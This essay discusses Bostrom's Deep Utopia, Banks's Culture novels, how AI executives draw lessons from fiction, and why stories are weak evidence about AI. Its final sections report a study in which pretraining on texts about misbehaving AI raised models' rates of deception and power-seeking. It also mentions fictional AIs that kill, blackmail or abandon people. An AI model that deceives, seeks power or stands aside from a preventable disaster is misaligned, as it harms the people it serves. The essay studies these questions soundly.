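In *Deep Utopia* (2024), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks what people would do if AI goes right. He made his name with *Superintelligence* (2014), about what might happen if it goes wrong. In the condition he calls "post-instrumental", no practical purpose requires human effort, and people can use machines to reshape their own nature.

Hammerton (2024), reviewing the book, explains that Bostrom distinguishes two problems. In "shallow redundancy", machines do everybody's job. Bostrom thinks people could cope with this fairly well if they learned to enjoy conversation, sport, nature and the arts, and points out that nobody considers retirement a failure. In "deep redundancy", machines also remove the reasons for much of what people do in their spare time. Nobody would need to exercise if tiny robots could train the body overnight, or to study if a machine could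 write new skills into the brain.

In the Clearer Thinking interview *The path to utopia (with Nick Bostrom)* (2024), Bostrom compares everyday necessities, such as earning the rent and brushing one's teeth, to an insect's outer skeleton, and wonders whether people would keep any shape without them. To rebuild a good life, he starts with pleasure, which he thinks people dismiss too easily, and adds beauty, truth or goodness for them to take pleasure in. He then adds activities with an "artificial purpose", which are games in Suits's sense. A golfer who could ask a machine to put the ball in every hole has to make hitting it there himself part of the goal.

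The blogger Scott Alexander, in *Book Review*, arranges Bostrom's suggestions by how strict a person is about what counts as cheating. Someone who objects only to artificial bliss could read great books with a great critic's understanding. Someone who wants a chance of failure could climb Everest on foot. The hardest people to satisfy want to make a difference to somebody else. For them, a friend could pledge to be sad unless they climb Everest, so that climbing it saves the friend from sadness.

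Scott Alexander finds this gimmicky, and it is, because the sadness exists only to give the climber something to cure. Bostrom suggests that people who want a purpose nobody has invented for their benefit could turn to rituals such as religious fasts, which no robot could keep for them. Alexander doubts that religion or sport would still have a point. If people became clever enough to work out which religion was true, he writes, going to church would mean no more to them than doing their taxes. If a computer could work out from a weightlifter's genes and training exactly how much she would lift next year, the gold medal would go to whichever of the most gifted few missed the fewest training sessions. That would ruin weightlifting as a contest, though perhaps not as a pastime, since thousands of people run marathons knowing they won't win.

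Scott Alexander was disappointed that Bostrom set none of the book's stories in utopia, and wasn't sure he could write one himself. He most liked an idea that Bostrom mentions only in passing, of places where the machines don't operate and a climber who falls really dies. Alexander asked what should happen if someone lying in a crevasse there shouts that she has changed her mind. Such a place would be like the borders in Banks's novels, but inside utopia and only for volunteers. A novelist could set an exciting book there, but nothing outside would depend on whether the climber reached the top.

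Bostrom is less sure that lives like these would have meaning. According to the philosopher Thaddeus Metz, a meaningful life has to produce something of value, which people couldn't do if all their efforts were redundant. Bostrom asks why it wouldn't be enough to love and appreciate what is good, which people in utopia would have more opportunity to do. Hammerton finds this plausible but incomplete, because Bostrom doesn't defend it against rival theories or work out how much pleasure would make up for a given loss of meaning.

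The need for purpose may also be less universal than Bostrom assumes. McCluskey, in *Book review*, thinks Bostrom is asking on behalf of people much like himself, left-wing academics in rich Western countries. Bostrom only briefly mentions that some Eastern cultures discourage attachment to purpose, which McCluskey considers a better answer than Bostrom's main ones. A reader of the review found it implausible that people would stay sad about having nothing left to discover when they could engineer the sadness away.

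That would be a change of emotions like the one Yudkowsky considered, and it would be hard to object if adults chose it for themselves. But it would be risky for everyone to choose it. People who no longer minded being useless might also stop minding whether anyone consulted them, and would then be slow to notice if the AI began to neglect them. The passengers in *WALL-E* are content in much the same way.

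### Being needed by someone in particular

Metz's condition may be easier to meet than it looks, because people value some things only when a particular person provides them. Cuthbertson's *AI and the meaning of life* describes what Bostrom calls "sociocultural entanglement", which includes caring for someone you love and making them a present by hand. Parents keep a drawing because their own child made it, and they wouldn't want to swap it for a much better one by a superintelligence. The Culture needs a human to play against the emperor of Azad, but unlike the child, Gurgeh might have been replaced by another good player.

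Bostrom thinks a superintelligence could build a perfect substitute even for a parent, so a father who insisted on bringing up his own daughter might be doing her a little harm. Spencer Greenberg, who interviewed him for Clearer Thinking, had a similar worry about friendship. A friend had told Greenberg that she would still rather talk about her problems with him than with an AI, but that she didn't feel that way about all her friends.

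AI will probably take over some of what friends and parents do now, and friends may ask less often for advice, even from people who give it well. But an AI could perfectly replace a parent only if the child didn't care who put her to bed, and most children care a great deal. If an aligned AI understood children better than a father did, it could teach him what it knew, and his daughter would get most of the benefit without losing him.

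Mattering to someone also has the advantage that everybody can do it. Any number of people can be somebody's brother, for example, but people who want to save the world are competing for a role they can't all have. Bostrom gives the similar example of two billionaires who each want the largest yacht in the world. One of them will be disappointed, however rich they become.

Thrillers depend on the scarce kind of importance because they need a hero the world can't do without. Suits's builder, the climber in the crevasse and the bass in the choir don't need that kind of importance, as long as they have some freedom and company. Even Yudkowsky, whose demands come closest to a thriller writer's, wants humanity to choose its future together, and a choice shared by eight billion people doesn't depend on one hero. A story can therefore be right that its hero needs to matter but wrong about how. With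 a benevolent superintelligence in his world, Ethan Hunt would have stayed at his engagement party, and he would still have mattered there because no machine could have taken his place.

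## What these stories can tell us about a future with aligned AI

Several people who run AI companies have described Banks's Culture as a guide to where their work could lead. *The Digital Tech Broligarchy's Interest in Left-Wing Science Fiction* (Boucher and McAvan, 2026) quotes Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind calling the series "the best picture of a post-AGI future". Mark Zuckerberg of Meta chose *The Player of Games* for his public reading list in 2015. Jeff Bezos, whose company Amazon tried to adapt the novels for television, called Banks a personal favourite. These men have a large say in what sort of AI gets built, so it matters how much anyone can learn from the novels.

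### What AI leaders infer from the Culture

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, gives the fullest argument in *Machines of Loving Grace*, his 2024 essay on the good that AI could do. He describes how Gurgeh beats the emperor of Azad at a game in which a player's strategy tends to reveal his politics. He takes the win to show that the Culture's values are "a winning strategy" even in a game that a ruthlessly competitive society designed. He explains this by arguing that simple moral intuitions add up. Almost everyone agrees that children shouldn't die of preventable diseases. It is a short step from there to saying that this applies to everybody's children, and another to saying that people should work together to prevent those diseases. He thinks steps like these tend to lead to the rule of law and democracy, and that AI could get people there sooner.

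He may be right about the intuitions, but Gurgeh's victory doesn't support him, because Banks chose the winner. Even as a thought experiment, the match is a poor test of values, since an empire with the Culture's advantages might also have won. The Culture picked Gurgeh from trillions of people, gave him a superintelligent sparring partner for the voyage, and sent along a drone that made him angry when his play lacked conviction.

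Amodei adds that a well-known post by the blogger Scott Alexander has the same thesis. That post is also a story, as the investor Albert Wenger points out in Continuations' *Machina Deus*. Wenger also notes that anyone who hasn't read Banks could think the passage about Gurgeh is only about values, when the Culture is a civilisation ruled by "machine gods". Amodei's passage doesn't mention these rulers, the Minds. A reader might want the Culture's values without the Minds, but Banks never shows whether the values would last without them.

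Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, has praised the Culture for longer than most. In 2018 he called himself a utopian anarchist of the kind Banks described, and SpaceX named two of its floating landing platforms after ships in *The Player of Games*. He draws a mainly economic lesson from the books. At an investment forum in November 2025, he said they help people "get a sense for what a probable positive AI future is like", according to Briefly's *Elon Musk says AI and robotics will make money 'irrelevant'*. Fortune (2025) reports that he noted the absence of money in the novels and guessed that it will eventually stop being relevant here too. On a podcast released later that month, which Fortune (2025) also reported, he described money as a "database for labor allocation" that nobody would need once robots could satisfy every human want.

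By July 2026, Elon Musk was telling *The Economist* that AI might exceed the sum of human intelligence in about five years, and that work would then be optional, like growing vegetables when the shops already sell them. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026), in *Elon's Favorite Sci-Fi Prophet Was Wrong*, replies that the Culture rests on four assumptions. Two concern space travel and alien life. The other two, which he considers very unlikely, are that AI produces limitless material abundance and that its priorities match those of a great many human and humanlike species.

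The novels can't settle who is right about abundance. Banks gave the Culture more than its people could use, so it was consistent to leave out money. But he also imagined an exception in *Look to Windward*, where people trade favours for concert tickets until they have almost reinvented money. Musk's forecast has a similar exception. He told the forum that electricity and mass would still be limited, and in October 2026 he suggested that watts, joules and tonnes would replace today's currencies. Joules would still be money if people could save them and spend them on things like concert tickets.

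In that October interview, which InternetUA's *Без грошей і роботи* (2026) summarises in Ukrainian, Musk also draws a lesson from *2001: A Space Odyssey*. He believes that forcing a superintelligence to accept contradictions would drive it mad. In his example, the ship's computer, HAL 9000, is ordered to take the astronauts to a mysterious monolith and to keep the monolith secret from them, and it concludes that the safest course is to deliver them dead. Contradictory orders may well make an AI dangerous, but engineers would have to establish that by testing real AIs, because HAL's breakdown shows only that a storyteller thought it a good motive for a murderous computer.

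When the interviewer asked whether a superintelligence would control people, Musk said it would most likely leave us alone, since humans don't micromanage chimpanzees in the jungle. This resembles a noninterference code, but with no principle behind it, and it fits badly with the Culture, whose Minds house, feed and cure everybody. Humans don't feed wild chimpanzees, and have taken much of their forest while hardly thinking about them. Musk's other reason for hope is that a curious AI would want to look after humanity, because a universe with people on many planets is more interesting than one without them.

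Boucher and McAvan worry less about these forecasts than about what the novels can be used to excuse. They argue that the Culture appeals to technology executives because its happy ending seems to justify disruption now, and that Special Circumstances provides a model for doing wrong for the sake of good. They say they don't think the fiction determines what anybody does. Their caution is sensible, since the executives' remarks above are about values, abundance and living alongside AI, not secret agents. They are more persuasive when they say that such novels can take the politics out of power, because the argument about who should control the machines ended thousands of years before a Culture novel opens.

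Ferguson advises reading a different author, whom his subtitle calls "science fiction's arch-realist". A more realistic novelist may well have better judgement, but his novels are still fiction.

### Generalising from fictional evidence

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* explains what is wrong with treating stories as observations. *Generalization From Fictional Evidence*, by Nesov, Ravid and steven0461, traces the phrase to a talk he gave in 2003 and defines the fallacy as drawing conclusions about the real world from statements that somebody invented and selected to write fiction.

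Banks invented the Minds, so his books don't record how superintelligences behave. He also kept the inventions that made good stories, so the books would be a biased sample even if every scene were plausible. The Culture novels show an unrepresentative handful of the Culture's citizens, just as science fiction in general shows an unrepresentative handful of possible AIs. Yudkowsky borrows an example from Nick Bostrom, who asked when anyone last saw a film in which humanity suddenly goes extinct without warning. That may be much more probable than a war in which human heroes drive off an army of robots, but it wouldn't be much fun to watch, and neither would a film in which a kind machine quietly prevents every disaster.

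Yudkowsky thinks correcting for the bias towards excitement wouldn't be enough, because a story can't express uncertainty. He illustrates this with a parody in which Bob Merkelthud enters an alien spacecraft carrying a titanium sword with 30% probability, a crowbar with 20% probability and a black discus from the ruins of Stonehenge with 45% probability. An author has to decide what a character is holding, even if the character is uncertain. Jonze likewise had to decide how many others Samantha loves, and he chose 641, which sounds like knowledge although he could have picked any other number.

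The parody also shows how much a story can narrow a debate before it starts. Yudkowsky says that somebody who asks whether AIs will put us into capsules, as in *The Matrix*, has jumped to a 100-bit proposition without the 98 bits of evidence needed to make it worth considering. Each bit of evidence halves a list of equally likely possibilities, so 98 bits would narrow about 300 billion billion billion of them to one. The film presents one possibility without any evidence for it, and people then argue only about whether it will happen. Journalists did something similar when they asked Yudkowsky whether the future would be like *2001* or like *A.I.* Asking whether we are heading for the Culture or the Terminator also leaves out nearly everything that could happen.

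Yudkowsky once made the mistake himself. In a discussion of whether linking brains to computers would make people much cleverer, somebody cited Vinge's *Marooned in Realtime*, in which the most advanced traveller, Tunç Blumenthal, doesn't seem very powerful. Yudkowsky replied indignantly that Tunç had lost most of his hardware, then realised he was making excuses for a man who had never existed. He could properly have said only that Vinge chose to portray Tunç as crippled, for reasons that might or might not reflect Vinge's best forecast. Vinge did make that choice, so it deserves some weight as evidence.

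### How much weight a story deserves

The right weight for a piece of evidence depends on the *likelihood ratio*, which is how much more probable the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. To update a belief, we multiply our starting odds by this ratio.

A story in which a kind superintelligence steps back and leaves most things to people is weak evidence that an aligned one would really do so. Suppose 80% of stories about kind superintelligences would have the machine step back if aligned AI would, and 70% would even if aligned AI would not, because the plot needs room for a hero. The likelihood ratio is then 80/70, or about 1.14. If we start with even odds, one such story should raise our belief from 50% to 53%.

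These percentages are invented. Nobody has met an aligned superintelligence, so a story can depend on what one would really do only through its author's insight. Perhaps one writer in ten works this out correctly and portrays it faithfully. If the other nine follow the needs of the plot, and seven of them have the machine step back, then 80% of stories show it stepping back if a real one would, and 70% if a real one wouldn't. If no writer has any insight, the two percentages are equal, and the story shouldn't change our minds.

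With the same numbers, a story that breaks the convention is stronger evidence than one that follows it. The machine stays and keeps helping in 20% of stories if aligned AI would step back, and in 30% if it wouldn't. If we start out 50% confident that aligned AI would step back, one such story lowers that to 40%. Banks's decision to have the Minds stay and keep helping therefore deserves more attention than another novelist's decision to send the AI away.

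Details that no plot requires can be even stronger evidence. If 40% of stories would include a detail when it is true of aligned AI, and only 10% when it isn't, the likelihood ratio is four, and a single story that includes it raises our confidence that it is true from 50% to 80%. The ratio would still be four if only one writer in ten were insightful, provided the others included the detail in only about one story in 27. One candidate is the Culture's habit of holding referendums, since the heroes' missions seldom depend on one.

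Ten stories in which the AI steps back are weaker evidence than ten independent judgements would be. Their writers share a convention, since they all need something for a human to do, and they have read one another. If the stories were independent, their ratios of 1.14 each would multiply to about 3.8, raising our belief from 50% to 79%. If they amount to three independent judgements, our belief should rise to 60%. If all ten simply follow the convention, our belief should stay at 53%, the same as after one story.

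### What fiction can do without being evidence

Amodei admits in a footnote that bringing in Gurgeh breaks his own rule against making the essay about science fiction. He argues that people have few other places to find "expansive thought experiments about the future". This is a good reply to Yudkowsky if the story works as a thought experiment.

A thought experiment can prove something when the conclusion follows from the set-up. Galileo imagined tying a light stone to a heavy one. If heavier things fall faster, the light stone should slow the heavy one down, but the pair is heavier than either stone and so should fall faster than both. We can see that the assumption leads to a contradiction without dropping any stones. Parts of "With Folded Hands" work in the same way. The ban on driving follows from the humanoids' rule, and readers can check each step. By contrast, nothing in the set-up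 of *The Player of Games* forces Gurgeh to win, so Banks could have made him lose without contradicting himself.

A story can also show that an outcome is conceivable. Anyone who insists that a superintelligence must either serve us or destroy us has to explain what is wrong with the example of Samantha, who does neither. But a conceivable outcome may still be impossible. The Slow Zone seems clear until a reader asks why a brain works there and a slightly better machine doesn't.

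The most valuable thing a reader gets from a story is often a question. Robin Hanson learned more from asking why nobody in *Her* loses a job to the AIs than he could have learned by believing the film. In his later essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei uses fiction more safely than he did with Gurgeh. He opens with a scene from the film *Contact*, in which a panel asks an astronomer what single question she would put to an alien civilisation. She says she would ask how they survived their technological adolescence without destroying themselves. Amodei borrows her question and looks for an answer in the behaviour of real AI systems and governments.

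Stories are also good for testing values, because readers' reactions are real even when the plot is fictional. A little over a year after his warning about fictional evidence, Yudkowsky wrote his essay on the Culture, in which he asked readers whether they would want to live beneath the Minds. Their disagreement was evidence about what people want, but not about what a Mind would do.

An author can also rig this sort of test. Readers can check for rigging by changing one detail at a time and seeing whether their reaction changes. Someone horrified by "With Folded Hands" could take out the brain surgery and see whether the rest still seems as bad. Someone charmed by the Culture could imagine that the Minds are just as kind but never hold a vote.

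A story can justify taking an outcome seriously, or doubting an argument that overlooked it, but it isn't evidence of how likely the outcome is. A regulator who has seen *Her* might sensibly ask an AI company what its customers would do if their assistants disappeared overnight, but would be foolish to treat the film as a reason to plan for assistants falling in love with one another and leaving.

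Yudkowsky also objects that other people's imaginations stop us from using our own. He writes that remembered stories "rush in and do your thinking for you". The best protection is probably to work out what we expect before reading the novels, and then to read several that disagree.

### Checking an author's choice

Sometimes we want to treat a story as a clue to what a thoughtful writer expects. Three checks help separate the writer's opinion from the needs of the plot.

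An author's nonfiction can help show whether a story reflects what the author believed. Banks's essay on the Culture describes the same capable, kindly machines as his novels, and the same shortage of necessary work for humans. Vinge predicts superhuman minds in his essays, but his most famous setting keeps them out of most of the galaxy. Where an author's essays and plots differ, the essays are the better guide to what the author thought.

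Another check is whether the feature would remain if the story had no human hero. The Culture's referendums would, but Samantha's departure probably wouldn't, since without Theodore there would be nobody to leave. The Minds' willingness to look after everybody passes easily, because Banks kept it even though it forced him to send his heroes outside the Culture to find anything to do.

It also helps to know whether the author has disowned the feature. Vinge called the Zones a gimmick, and Banks came to regret the Referers. Interviews are useful because writers are often frank about their devices, but an author's silence proves little, since many never discuss such things.

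A feature that passes all three checks shows what its author believed, but the author could still be wrong. Banks began developing the Culture in the 1970s, when no computer could hold a conversation, and he made it a place where he would have liked to live. It is a careful guess and worth having, but it comes from one hopeful man. The checks also can't detect a mistake that everybody made, such as the old expectation that thinking machines would be good at facts and bad at small talk.

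### What stories do to people's expectations

Even when a story is poor evidence, it can change what people expect. In Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI*, Emilia Javorsky of the Future of Life Institute said that when the institute began to talk about the risks of AI, every article about its work had a Terminator in it. The article also cites a University of Texas at Austin public opinion study which found that entertainment strongly shapes how people see AI.

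In *Scary Robots* (2019), Stephen Cave, Kate Coughlan and Kanta Dihal measured some of these expectations by surveying 1,078 people in the United Kingdom about four hopes and four fears common in stories about AI. A quarter of the respondents thought that AI meant robots. Only two of the eight ideas, an easier life and a longer one, caused more excitement than concern. The paper pairs the hope of an easier life with the fear that people will become obsolete, and readers of Banks will recognise both. The survey can't show how much of the worry came from fiction, because people also read the news, and some may have lost jobs to machines.

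An experiment at the MIT Media Lab comes closer to isolating the effect of a story. Pat Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2023) asked 310 people to talk to one of two mental-health chatbots. Beforehand, they told some people that the chatbot had caring motives, some that it was manipulative and the rest that it had no motives. The description was unrelated to which chatbot a person used, but people who expected a caring chatbot found it more trustworthy and more effective. With the more advanced chatbot, the conversations also drifted towards what people expected, because suspicious people wrote suspiciously and the chatbot replied in kind.

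Scientific American concludes from this that if fiction teaches us to expect the worst from AI, we may get it. The experiment supports a narrower conclusion, because participants read a short description of one product, not a novel, and the outcome was the tone of a conversation. Whether a superintelligence is benevolent depends far more on how its makers design it than on whether its users are polite.

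Films also tend to leave out how AI is designed. Sci-fi Interfaces' *Untold AI*, a series of blog posts from 2018, compares the lessons of films and television programmes about AI, from *Metropolis* (1927) to those of 2017, with what researchers want done about it. The researchers' demands come from manifestos by groups that work on AI, and include giving machines goals that match ours, making their reasoning understandable, and being able to correct or unplug them without retaliation. The blogger matched these demands to the lessons on screen and looked for any demand or lesson without a match. He calls the method unscientific, since one person did all the sorting. He excused film-makers from one demand, for better tools to design AI, because design and research make poor cinema. Leaving design out is a serious omission for anybody who wonders where benevolent AI might come from, because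 viewers meet the machine after its makers have succeeded or failed.

The series also has figures that show how selection might work. The blogger averaged the critics' Rotten Tomatoes scores for the productions that taught each lesson. Those in which AI can't fool us averaged 96%, and those in which AI diminishes its users averaged 95%. Stories about a machine that sticks rigidly to its goal averaged 53%, and those about one that interprets instructions in surprising ways averaged 52%, although researchers worry a lot about both. He warned film-makers that premises near the bottom of the list were unlikely to succeed. A producer who took that advice would make fewer stories about the dangers that researchers consider most realistic. The numbers are rough, since some lessons appear in only a few productions and all of *Black Mirror* counts as one.

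In this collection, *Her* is the only film in which an AI evolves quickly and people stop mattering to it. Sci-fi Interfaces describes abandonment as one of the best things a rogue AI could do to us, but an unlikely one. An AI that didn't care about people would more likely use them as raw material for its own goals. An ending in which the AI leaves is therefore a poor guide to how either kind of AI would behave, because one that cares about people has reasons to stay, and one that doesn't has no particular reason to leave our resources behind.

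Campaigners have tried to encourage better stories about AI. The Future of Life Institute ran a contest for hopeful television scripts, and a winning entry is set in a town where AI serves every resident equally well. The writer still needed a murder, the town's first in a generation, to start the plot.

### Training AI on stories about AI

Fiction may also affect AI models. A language model learns by predicting large amounts of text, including a lot of science fiction. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei warns that stories of AI rebelling against humanity could shape a model's expectations about its own behaviour and lead it to rebel. He also thinks a model might pick up a power-hungry personality from fiction, much as some people enjoy the idea of being an evil mastermind. If he is right, stories about AI can help bring about the behaviour they describe.

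Cameron Tice, Puria Radmard and colleagues tested a version of this idea in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026). They trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The training texts differed in how much they discussed AI and in whether the AI behaved well or badly. The researchers then gave the models situations in which an AI could do the right thing or something harmful, such as deceiving people or seeking power, and recorded how often the models chose the harmful option.

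The model trained on ordinary text scored 45% on this measure of misalignment. Adding many synthetic documents about AI behaving well lowered the score to 9%, and adding documents about AI behaving badly raised it. The later training that turns a raw model into an assistant weakened these differences but didn't remove them.

This is a large effect from a fairly simple change, and the study's design makes it likely that the added documents caused it. The study doesn't show how much published fiction matters, because its documents were synthetic and written for the purpose. Choosing the right answer in a described situation is also easier than behaving well during a long task, and much larger models may respond differently. While these questions remain open, some people are already acting on the idea. In 2025 Scott Alexander's grants programme gave $5,000 towards producing several thousand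 machine-written novels in which AI turns out well, in the hope that future models would learn from them.

Neither the experiment nor the novels project set out to test the devices that writers use to keep humans relevant. The researchers asked whether a model would deceive people or grab power, not whether it would let a disaster happen out of respect for human freedom, abandon people who relied on it, or invent a mission to make somebody feel useful. These behaviors could be harder to spot than rebellion, because in fiction they usually belong to the kind machines. A collection of stories about well-behaved AI might include the *Star Trek* crews who leave a dying planet alone and the Minds who blackmail Gurgeh for a good cause.

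Researchers could test this fairly easily by writing pairs of stories that are identical except that the AI prevents the catastrophe in one and stands aside so that a human can in the other. They could train one model on the first versions and another on the second, then describe a town with a burst dam and a machine able to close the gates, and ask both models what the machine should do. If the second model left the gates for a hero to close, it would be applying a convention meant to preserve the plot to a situation where doing so could drown the town.
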